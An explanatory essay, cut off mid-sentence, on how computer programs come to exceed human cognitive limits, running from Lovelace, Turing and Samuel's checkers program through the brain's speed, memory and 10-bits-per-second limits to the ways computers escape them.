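# How computer programs come to exceed the limits of the human brain

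## What does it mean for a program to go beyond human limits?

The human brain can perceive, hold in mind, learn and work out only so much in a given time. These bounds are called cognitive limits, and computer programs have been exceeding them since the first machines did arithmetic. They do so in two ways. Some programs follow a procedure that people wrote and fully understand. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster than any person and almost without error, but its engineers understood every step and could check any answer on paper. Other programs learn for themselves how to do a task. The makers of a program that learns from its own games write in the rules and set up the learning, but the program may then find a winning move that none of them would have found, and they may struggle to explain why it wins.

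The calculator's arithmetic is an engineered capability, meaning an ability that follows from a procedure its makers wrote and understood. The winning move comes from an emergent capability, an ability that the makers did not write in and that arose from training, from search or from the interaction of simple parts. (Some researchers keep the word "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly as programs grow, and they dispute whether any do.)

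Most of the emergent capabilities that people now argue about belong to neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a picture, a board position or a piece of text as a list of numbers. It multiplies these by parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to each sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero, then repeats the process on the results. With arbitrary parameters the output is noise, so training searches for better ones. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this millions or billions of times. Where there is no right answer to copy, as in a game, the programmer can supply a reward, and training makes the rewarded actions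 more likely. This is called reinforcement learning.

A language model is a neural network trained first to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For example, training raises the probability that "Paris" follows "The capital of France is". Programmers write the training procedure, which sets the model's parameters (many billions of them in large models), but they don't write a rule about France into the program.

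### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

Even before electronic computers existed, people suspected that a machine could only give back what they put into it. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

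Lovelace still expected the engine to exceed human limits. In the same notes she pointed to the tables of the moon's motion, for which three astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients. Their results differed even in sign for 14 of these, and agreed exactly for only 101 of the rest. Most such discrepancies came from computational errors, which she expected the engine to remove. People also didn't need to work out a formula beforehand, as long as they knew the series of operations. An engineered capability can therefore go well past what people manage by hand, as Lovelace saw before any such machine existed.

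*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) responds to Lovelace's denial that machines could be original. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that learn, but this didn't show that such machines were impossible. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have mimicked any other digital computer, including one that learns. He argued that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow from something they were taught, in reply to the objection that machines never do anything really new. He also rejected the claim that machines can never surprise us, saying that they often surprised him, mostly because he had been hasty in calculating what they would do. He thought that people who consider such surprise impossible assume that a mind that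 knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

But surprise is a poor test of whether an ability is emergent. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from watching it. They could baffle an outsider, but Turing had written the program and knew how it worked.

His better argument, near the end of the paper, starts from a labour estimate. He guessed that a program able to converse competently would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job, if they discarded nothing. He proposed instead to write a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and to teach it, partly by rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very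 largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas someone using a computer for calculation wants a clear picture of its state at every moment.

Turing explained that a machine can change some of its rules while following fixed ones, because the rules of learning stay the same and learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily. Similarly, people write the training procedure for a neural network, but training sets the network's parameters. The popular version of Lovelace's objection is that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do, but Turing noted that she did not use the word "only".

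### A program that outplayed its author

By 1955, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program that could learn, and he showed it on television the following year. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that, with only eight or ten hours of machine time, a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program.

The program looked a few moves ahead, gave each resulting position a score, and worked backwards on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum:

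score = piece advantage + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a feature of the board, such as mobility or control of the centre, and each c is a coefficient that determines how much that feature counts. (Samuel called the features "parameters", but a neural network's parameters correspond to his coefficients.) Samuel fixed the piece advantage himself, because it defined which game the program was trying to win. The program chose the sixteen features from a list of 38 and set their coefficients.

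It did this by playing itself, as two players that Samuel named Alpha and Beta. After each of its moves, Alpha compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead from the current one. If the new score was higher, the earlier one had been too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. Beta kept the same weights for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's scoring. After Alpha had failed about three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, to move it away from a way of scoring that had stopped improving.

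The program's play was "extremely poor" at the start of a first series of 28 games. By the third set of seven games, fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was described as "a better-than-average player". It had a good middle game but weak openings, and it still could not win with two kings against one king in a double corner.

This capability was partly emergent. Samuel supplied the features because he had found no satisfactory way to make the program invent its own, but the program learned the balance among them through play, and he could not have written that balance down in advance. At least one feature that seemed useful, a measure of how the pieces spread about a diagonal of the board, had nothing to do with ordinary checkers lore, and Samuel found it more or less by accident.

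People disagreed about the case from the start. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used the checkers programs as evidence against the idea that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Four months later, in the same journal, Samuel argued the opposite, writing that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*).

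Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than it seems. Samuel meant that any intentions a machine appears to have are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. Wiener was concerned with whether the designer can foresee or follow the machine's tactics. Both were right about the checkers program, because Samuel gave it the aim of winning and a method for finding good coefficients, but not the coefficients themselves. Wiener's point is the relevant one for human limits, because a method that a person understands completely can still lead to results that the person could not have reached.

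### Faster, more, or better

A program can exceed people by doing the same thing faster, by combining more parts or more information, or by thinking better. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme versions speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5* (Grace, 2014), a set of reading-group notes on the book, compares them to the ways one baker may be better than another, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

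Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example, which *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes, is a simulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a living one. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that rate equal about four and a half years of thinking at human speed.

The Effective Altruism Forum's glossary entry *Collective superintelligence* defines the term as a system of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any current thinking system. Corporations come closest, but AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that Bostrom reserves the term for something much more powerful. More minds help most when the work can be divided. In Grace's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person running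 at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. She suspects that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can, except perhaps work that benefits from the members' different knowledge and approaches.

Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to define. A system that has it can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, though it need not be any faster at the tasks they can do. The usual illustration is the gap between humans and other animals, since a dog would not follow a proof even if it had more time.

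Bostrom has in mind systems that beat people at nearly everything. Samuel's program was far more limited, but it shows the same differences in speed, information and judgement on a small scale. It was fast enough to score a position in 7.5 milliseconds, or up to four thousand in the thirty seconds it usually had for a move. A person with a pencil could do the same sums in a few weeks. Another version had more information, because it stored some 53,000 positions from earlier games along with their scores. Each stored score already reflected three moves of looking ahead, so a three-move search that reached one was in effect six moves deep. Learning coefficients used no extra time per move and no extra storage as it went on, so any gain from it was an improvement in judgement. Real programs combine the three, and it usually takes some work to find out which one is responsible for a win.

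### Better than whom?

"Superhuman" is a useful word only if it means better than a stated group of humans, on a stated task, under stated conditions. In checkers, the answer has depended on the group. By 1959 Samuel's program played better than he did and, in the opinion of those who watched it, better than the average player. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) described a much stronger version that was "still unable to outplay checker masters". In 1994 a program called Chinook took the world title without winning a game of the match, because the champion, Marion Tinsley, gave up the title for health reasons after six draws. The verdict was firmer by 2001, when Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* ranked the best programs for checkers, Othello and Scrabble above the best human players, and those for chess and backgammon roughly level with the champion.

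Journalists carelessly reported that Samuel's checkers program had beaten a master and solved the game, but neither was true. According to *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, a history page at the University of Alberta, the impression that checkers was finished led researchers to move to chess and largely ignore checkers for over 25 years.

An average person is a weak standard for claims about the limits of the brain, since another person may do far better. The best expert is a stronger standard, but experts usually compete alone, from memory and against a clock, while people doing serious work usually have paper, colleagues, libraries and software. A calculator outperforms any unaided person at long multiplication, but not someone who also has a calculator. A team with tools and time is therefore the hardest group to beat. How much harder depends on the task, because ten people can divide up a large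 calculation but gain much less from working together on a problem that can't be divided.

The time people are given matters as much as the team. Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine's behaviour, but he worried that they might do so only long after the machine had finished its task. A driver who works out what the car is doing a second too late will still crash. A program may therefore be superhuman compared with people who have a second, but not compared with the same people given a year. The first comparison is the one needed when deciding whether to let a program act on its own. Judging whether the program has found something human thought could not reach requires the second, which takes much more time and effort to run.

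## How does the brain's hardware limit human problem-solving?

A person has the same brain whether they work on a problem for a second or a year. That brain has 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and runs on about 20 watts, according to *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. The way neurons work explains fairly directly why people find some things hard. Nobody has yet shown how it explains much of the rest, including why people can follow only one train of thought at a time.

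### Slow signals and a small energy budget

A neuron adds up the signals it receives from other neurons. If the total is high enough, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon and passes a chemical signal to other neurons across small junctions called synapses. A spike lasts about a millisecond and the neuron then needs a moment to recover, so even a fast neuron fires only a few hundred times a second. Most fire far less often. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the average in the mammalian cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at a few spikes a second.

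A signal takes a few milliseconds to get from one neuron to the next. People can recognise an object in about half a second, which leaves time for perhaps a hundred such steps in a row. So few steps are enough for such a hard task only because the brain does a huge number of things at the same time.

Distance adds to the delay. Thin, uninsulated axons carry spikes at about a metre a second, and the thickest, which have a fatty sheath, at around 100. Crossing 15 centimetres of brain therefore takes 150 milliseconds at the slow speed and 1.5 at the fast one. The brain could be quicker if all its long axons were thick, but doubling an axon's width quadruples its volume. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of language in people and machines, reports that an axon's volume and energy use both rise with the square of the rate at which it transmits.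 The brain therefore saves space and energy by sending only what is needed, as slowly as possible.

The brain's twenty watts come to about 410 kilocalories a day, roughly a fifth of what an adult eats. Neurons use most of the energy in the brain's grey matter to fire spikes and pass them across synapses. In the human cortex, according to Xie and Alanwar, communication between neurons uses 35 times as much energy as computation does. Peter Lennie calculated in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003) that spikes use so much energy that perhaps fewer than one in a hundred cortical neurons can be highly active at once.

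### Why not a bigger brain?

A larger brain could hold more neurons, but some of the resources it needs grow faster than the number of neurons. The human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, or more than a thousand per neuron. If every neuron connected to the same share of the others as the brain grew, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of connections. Large brains avoid this by linking most neurons only to others nearby, which leaves relatively few long axons to connect distant regions.

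Those long axons also have to span greater distances in larger brains. Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their rhythms stayed at similar frequencies. Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer, whom Jiang cites, think a few thick, fast axons may make up for the added distance. But thick axons take up space that could have held more neurons.

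Heat is a weaker constraint. Nearly all the energy the brain uses becomes heat, and a brain twice as wide would have eight times the tissue but only four times the surface. But blood carries most of the heat away, so a larger brain would mainly need more blood and food. Birth also constrains brain size. A human baby's head fits tightly through its mother's pelvis, even though its brain is less than a third of its adult size. Anthropologists disagree about whether the newborn's brain is limited by the pelvis or by the energy a mother can supply during pregnancy, but in either case the brain keeps growing for years after birth. Elephants and many whales have much heavier brains than humans, so these constraints don't set a fixed maximum size.

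### How much computing does the brain do?

Multiplying 100 trillion synapses by a few spikes a second gives a few hundred trillion synaptic signals a second. This falls within Ralph Merkle's 1989 estimate of 10¹² to 10¹⁵ logical operations a second, cited in *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019). Joseph Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), arrived at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ by a similar count of the brain's parts. The top of that range is ten thousand times the bottom because nobody knows how much detail matters. One synaptic signal might be worth a single operation or a hundred, and a neuron's branches may do calculations of their own.

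Even an exact total of the brain's signals, which number hundreds of trillions a second, would be a poor guide to what a person can do on purpose. To multiply 47 by 86 mentally, most people work out 47 × 80, remember 3,760 while they work out 47 × 6, and then add 282. Many forget the first number before they finish, even though they have to remember only four digits for about ten seconds.

### Seven items, or four

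Those four digits have to stay in working memory, the small store that holds items a person is using to think. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and tried to repeat it in order. They could repeat about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable words.

People can repeat back about nine binary digits, or about five words drawn from a list of a thousand. The difference would be larger if memory held a fixed amount of information. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a binary digit carries one bit, while a word from the list carries about ten. People were therefore holding roughly 9 bits in one case and 50 in the other. Miller concluded that memory span depends on the number of chunks, or familiar units, and much less on how much information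 each contains. He described an experimenter, Sidney Smith, who taught himself to treat groups of binary digits as single numbers and could then repeat about 40 digits.

Seven overstates the capacity of short-term memory itself, because people can silently repeat a list and group its items as they hear it. Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) reviews experiments that made both difficult. In some, people repeated an irrelevant word aloud while they memorised. In others, the list stopped without warning, or coloured squares appeared too briefly to be grouped, then reappeared, perhaps with one colour changed. Under these conditions people remembered about four items, usually three to five. Psychologists still disagree about whether short-term memory has four separate places or one resource that is spread more thinly with each new item.

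### One decision at a time

People also have trouble making two decisions at once, even very easy ones. In a typical experiment, a person presses one of two keys to report whether a tone is high or low, and names a letter that appears shortly after the tone. The person names the letter at normal speed if it appears a second after the tone, but answers late if it appears only a fifth of a second after. Showing the letter another tenth of a second earlier makes the delay almost a tenth of a second longer. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. The person seems unable to start choosing the second answer until they have chosen the first, although seeing and hearing can overlap without much difficulty, and so can the movements.

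Practice can greatly reduce this delay. Schumacher and colleagues reported in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (2001) that, after a few sessions, some people did two such tasks together almost as well as separately. Other psychologists think practice only shortens each choice until the two no longer overlap. If Schumacher and colleagues are right, the delay comes from how people organise unfamiliar tasks and isn't a fixed property of neurons.

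Choosing takes longer when there are more options. In Hick's 1952 experiment, which Zheng and Meister describe, people pressed the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps lit up. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so going from two lamps to four added about as much time as going from four to eight. Later work put the rate at about 5 bits per second, or 200 milliseconds per bit. *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019) found an increase of only 32 milliseconds per bit, but there the bits measured how surprising the next item in a sequence was. The time per bit evidently depends a good deal on the task.

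### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister collected such measurements from the better part of a century and concluded that human throughput, the rate at which a person turns information into choices, is about 10 bits per second whatever the task. Their main example is a typist copying a handwritten page. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, and with five characters to a word this gives:

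2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The figure of one bit per character is low because English is predictable. A reader who has seen "the next let" hardly needs the rest of the word. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter for English text, which would put the typist at 10 to 15 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters. Most people are much slower than Zheng and Meister's typist. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits per second at one bit per character.

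The general formula subtracts noise from variety:

I = H(A) − H(A|C), where H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

H(A) is the entropy of a person's actions over one second, or how uncertain an observer is about which action a will come next, given the probability p(a) of each. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the context C, which includes the task and everything that has happened so far. For a typist who makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero. Two actions count as different only if the difference matters to the task, so hitting a key slightly harder adds no entropy.

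Zheng and Meister's figures for other tasks run from about 5 to 50 bits per second:

| Task | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key for a lit lamp | reaction times | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
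| Listening to a talk | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 7 to 9 letters per glance | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking | recordings in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | half-second views | 30 to 50 |

"About 10" is therefore a rough middle value, and speech and reading are clearly above it. Zheng and Meister note that their speech figure is too high because it includes much of the redundancy of language. Their reading figure is probably too high too. They assume that each glance lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in 7 to 9 new letters, but Xie and Alanwar give an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which is only about 20 letters a second. Some of the other calculations are also imprecise. For example, Zheng and Meister credit the best Tetris players with 7 bits per second, but the inputs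 they give (36 possible placements for a piece, and three or four pieces a second) would make it 15 to 20. These errors matter little compared with the size of the gap that Zheng and Meister want to explain.

The senses take in information far faster than the typist uses it. A single cone, one of the cells that detect colour in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. With 6 million cones, one eye has a capacity of about 1.6 billion bits per second, more than 100 million times the typist's rate.

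This ratio depends on where the signal is measured. The optic nerve has about a million axons, and at 50 spikes a second and 2 bits a spike it could carry at most 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of about 10 million, which researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because Zheng and Meister count fewer bits for the typist's letters when they are predictable, but count neighbouring cones as if they never carried the same information. Even so, the lowest of these figures is about a million times the typist's rate.

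### What the figure leaves out

The Rubik's cube record was meant to test whether the typist's fingers are the slow part. Tommy Cherry spent about 5.5 seconds looking at the cube and a little over 7 solving it blindfolded, so taking in the information was nearly as slow as acting on it. Having to memorise the cube could have slowed him down, but card memorisers, who have to remember the deck for at least five minutes, take in information at a similar rate.

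Zheng and Meister also argue that the feeling of seeing a whole scene in detail at a glance is an illusion. Sharpness and colour fall off quickly a few degrees from the centre of gaze, but people don't notice because they can always look again. Their estimate is low even for an apparent case of photographic memory, an artist who draws a city from memory after a 45-minute helicopter flight. If he got 1,000 buildings right, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second.

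The most serious criticism comes from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They argued in a published comment, which Xie and Alanwar summarise, that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They say this control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's throughput. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

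In Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister responded to those who raised unconscious processing. He said that a much higher unconscious rate is possible in principle, but that he knew of no case in which someone had demonstrably learned or responded that fast. He and Zheng did estimate a rate of 0.62 bits per second for one kind of automatic control in flies, using published recordings of how a tethered fly turns when its surroundings rotate. They admit that this covers only one dimension of flight and that a free insect may do better, so the estimate is weak evidence about a person catching their balance.

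The eyes may feed the brain large amounts of information that never becomes conscious. Kittens that grow up surrounded by vertical stripes develop a somewhat different visual cortex, but narrowing the range of angles they see from 180 degrees to 40 conveys only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This kind of unconscious learning takes in very little information, but that doesn't rule out other kinds that take in more.

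Jiang thinks the number is less strange than it looks, because it covers only the slowest and most compressed part of behaviour. Someone turning a Rubik's cube makes a few choices a second about which face to turn. Each turn also involves grip, muscle coordination and correction by touch, none of which adds bits unless it changes the outcome. Jiang adds that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist, and that its size is an open question. Zheng and Meister's evidence about pure thought comes from the game of Twenty Questions. If twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify what someone thought of in a few seconds, the choice carried at most about 20 bits. This estimate depends on how many things the person could have thought of, and reveals little about how much work the brain did to find one.

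Throughput limits how quickly people can take in a problem and report the answer, but it doesn't measure how much processing happens in between. A mathematician who thinks about a conjecture for a month and then answers "true" has produced one bit. Throughput also severely limits learning. At 10 bits per second, day and night for a hundred years, a person would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister calculate that the brain's synapses could store up to about 50 terabytes, so a lifetime is far too short to fill them.

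### Do slow neurons explain slow thought?

Reaction time is the easiest limit to trace to the brain's hardware. A signal has to pass from the eye through the brain to the hand, and the speed of axons and synapses sets a minimum for how long that takes. People also take longer to react when they have more options, which may have a similar cause. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* describes a model in which neurons signal by how often they fire. A circuit that receives such a signal has to wait for enough spikes to distinguish one message from another, and the wait is longer when there are more possible messages. The simulations reproduced several known patterns in human response times, which shows that spike rates could produce them, though other mechanisms might too.

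The link to hardware is weaker for working memory. *Storage of 7 ± 2 Short-Term Memories in Oscillatory Subcycles* (Lisman and Idiart, 1995) suggested that the neurons for each remembered item fire together in their own cycle of a fast brain rhythm, and that the whole set repeats with each cycle of a slower one. About seven fast cycles fit into one slow cycle, which would explain Miller's estimate of about seven items. If the true capacity is four, either the rhythms differ from those in the model or the limit has another explanation.

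The limit that is hardest to derive from the brain's hardware is that people pursue one train of thought at a time, even though their senses work in parallel. The first visual area of the cortex has about 10,000 modules, each analysing a small patch of the scene. Yet people at a party follow one conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. A player who could examine a thousand lines of play at once would have an enormous advantage.

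Zheng and Meister argue that neither noisy neurons nor redundant ones explain why people process information so slowly. A single neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person, and one fibre of the optic nerve can time an event to within a millisecond. The brain also doesn't seem to use its neurons as spare copies. In the primate retina, only one neuron of each type covers each point of the visual field, and a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a blind patch.

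The brain also seems to have enough neurons for making decisions. One realistic model of a simple decision circuit needs only 2,000. A fruit fly uses fewer than 200,000 to fly, find food and court mates, and the human prefrontal cortex, which helps to control plans and goals, has about 5,000 times as many. Psychologists often say that tasks compete for a limited resource, but in The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'* Meister called this talk "almost comically unspecific" about what the resource is.

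This is a good argument against a shortage of neurons, but it doesn't rule out a shortage of connections or energy. A thousand separate decision circuits would use little energy, but a thousand trains of thought that could all draw on the same memories and goals might use a lot, because communication in the cortex takes so much energy. But energy use is only a possible explanation until someone shows why it would limit people to one train of thought rather than three.

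Evolution may account for part of the limit. Early nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from danger, and an animal can be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest that abstract thought inherited this constraint. This fits with the way people often memorise cards, which is to imagine walking through a familiar place and leaving the cards along the route. Ten bits per second may also have been enough for human ancestors, because they lived where threats and opportunities changed slowly. Jiang mentions a proposal by Buzsáki that muscles help to set the brain's pace, since sending commands faster than the body can carry them out is of little use.

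The brain may need billions of neurons for such slow thought because it keeps switching between pieces of information. A driver looks from the road to the mirror to the speedometer, and each look requires a different few bits of what the eyes take in. Zheng and Meister speculate that rerouting information several times a second might take a lot of circuitry, and that experiments in which an animal repeats one simple choice would never reveal it. They consider the gap between what the senses take in and what people do with it unexplained, and none of these proposals yet predicts a figure near 10 bits per second.

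### Good enough, and how experts get further

People solve hard problems despite these limits, mostly by settling for less than the best answer. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for choosing sensibly within the limits of what one knows, has time for and can work out. In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), he proposed that people "satisfice", meaning that they decide what would be good enough, look at options one by one and take the first that meets that standard.

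Chess shows why this is sensible. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so looking ahead two moves for each side means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. At one a second, this would take more than nine days. A human player instead considers a few promising moves and stops at one that seems sound. The player can therefore miss a winning move that looks absurd. Resource-rational analysis, a more recent approach, is the study of which shortcuts make the best use of a limited brain. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) uses this approach to look for bottlenecks in mathematical problem-solving. Tom Griffiths, one of the founders of resource-rational analysis, argues that the brain's limits shape what human intelligence is.

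Experts can also get more out of the same working memory. William Chase and Simon, in *Perception in Chess* (1973), showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner a position from the middle of a real game for five seconds, and then asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood at random, the master's advantage disappeared. (Later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even then.)

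Chase and Simon could partly see how the master remembered the pieces. The players put pieces down in quick bursts separated by pauses, and the pieces in a burst usually belonged together, such as a castled king and the pawns in front of it. The master's bursts tended to contain more pieces. A master apparently remembers a few chunks, as a beginner does, but each of the master's chunks is a familiar arrangement of several pieces rather than a single knight or pawn.

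Chunking shifts much of the burden from working memory to learning, which is also slow. A master needs years to learn the patterns, which Simon later estimated to number in the tens of thousands, and they help only in positions that resemble earlier ones. Chunking also complicates the 10-bit figure, because a master recognizes patterns quickly and largely unconsciously, while the throughput estimate counts only the resulting choices.

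Words and symbols give everyone some of the same help. Xie and Alanwar describe research with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words. The Pirahã can match even a large set of objects one for one, but they make mistakes when they have to remember the quantity. Written notation helps further because the page holds the intermediate results that working memory would lose, so multiplying 47 × 86 is easy with a pencil.

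In mathematics, a name can stand for a definition that rests on many earlier ones. Aksenov and colleagues measured how much this shortens definitions in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. As definitions built on one another, their length grew exponentially when written out in full, but stayed roughly constant when earlier definitions were replaced by their names. Mathematicians can therefore work with an idea whose full statement nobody could keep in mind, but they must first learn what the names mean.

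Dividing the work among people adds brains and kinds of expertise, and it lets a research team follow several lines of thought at once, which no single member can do. But the members have to exchange their results by talking, reading and writing, at tens of bits per second at best. Research papers leave them less to read by omitting most of the failed attempts and turning a branching search into one story. Even so, a person who read at 238 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through only about 42 million words in a year.

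## Which of these limits do computers escape, and which remain?

Computers escape most of the brain's physical limits. For example, they can exchange billions of bits per second. But language models often make poor use of a long text even when all of it is available to them, and training them takes far more energy and experience than teaching a person. Extra speed also hardly helps with some problems.

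### Faster parts, and more of them

| | Brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | up to a few hundred spikes a second | billions of steps a second |
| Signal speed | 1 to 100 metres a second | about 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Size | has to fit in a skull | from one chip to a warehouse |
| Storage | fades and changes | exact until overwritten |
| Copying | impossible | exact, often within minutes |
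| Adding parts | impossible | more chips, memory and power |

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors, which take about 2 billion steps a second and are therefore ten million times faster. But a processor does much less in one step than a neuron does in one firing, which combines signals from thousands of synapses. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion operations to write one short word. At 100 tokens a second, a fairly typical rate, it writes about 4,500 words a minute. That is about 28 times as fast as a person giving a talk, a large advantage but far smaller than a factor of ten million.

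Computers are also limited by signal delay and heat. In one step of a processor that runs 2 billion steps per second, light travels only 15 centimetres. A signal takes about 1,000 steps to cross a warehouse through 100 metres of fibre, so engineers keep the parts that exchange the most data close together, much as the brain keeps most of its connections short. Processors have gained little in steps per second since the mid-2000s because faster switching made them too hot. Most of the progress since then has come from running more parts side by side.

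Extra processors, like extra people, help only with work that can be divided. If a twentieth of a job has to happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of processors can't finish it more than 20 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

### Copies that pool what they learn

Anyone who has a trained network's parameters can run the same network on another machine. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, considers this the main advantage digital machines have over brains. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) calls such a network immortal because it survives the loss of any particular computer. This approach requires a lot of energy and precisely made hardware. A machine could use much less power if it learned to exploit the quirks of its own analog circuits,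 as a brain does. But what it learned would work only on those circuits and would be lost with them, so Hinton calls this mortal computation.

Identical copies can also learn from different material and combine the results. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in two copies. Training on medical papers would raise it to 0.54 in one copy, and training on law reports would lower it to 0.48 in the other. The average change is +0.01, so both copies set it to 0.51. After they do this for every parameter, each copy has learned something from both sets of texts.

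This works only if a given parameter does the same job in both copies. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) points out that two networks may arrange their internal units differently, so averaging their parameters makes no sense unless the networks are extremely similar. The parameter that helps one network recognise plurals might help another recognise French. Human brains also lack this match, since no two people have the same set of synapses. A teacher therefore has to put what she knows into sentences, and the pupil's brain has to work out from them how to change its own synapses.

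Networks that don't match can still learn from each other's outputs. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes training a small network to reproduce the probabilities that a large one gives to each possible answer. If the large network rates a picture as 90 per cent likely to be a wolf and 9 per cent likely to be a husky, the small one learns that wolves look like huskies, which it could not learn from the label "wolf" alone. Hinton thinks mortal machines would have to pass on knowledge this way, which he describes as slow and painful.

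Copies of a digital model can pool what they learn much faster than people can share knowledge by speaking. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. At 10 bits per second, a person would need more than 3,000 years to pass on as much. In a 2025 lecture, summarised on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he said that digital minds are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

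These numbers exaggerate the difference in useful knowledge. The 10-bit figure leaves out anything a listener could have predicted, while the trillion bits include a lot of repetition and noise. Pooling also happens mainly during training. The copies that answer users normally keep their parameters fixed, so what one copy learns in a conversation doesn't reach the others unless the company later trains on that conversation.

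### Computing against communicating

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, describes the difference between people and machines with a single ratio. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, divides how much something can compute by how much it can communicate, and calls the result its embodiment factor:

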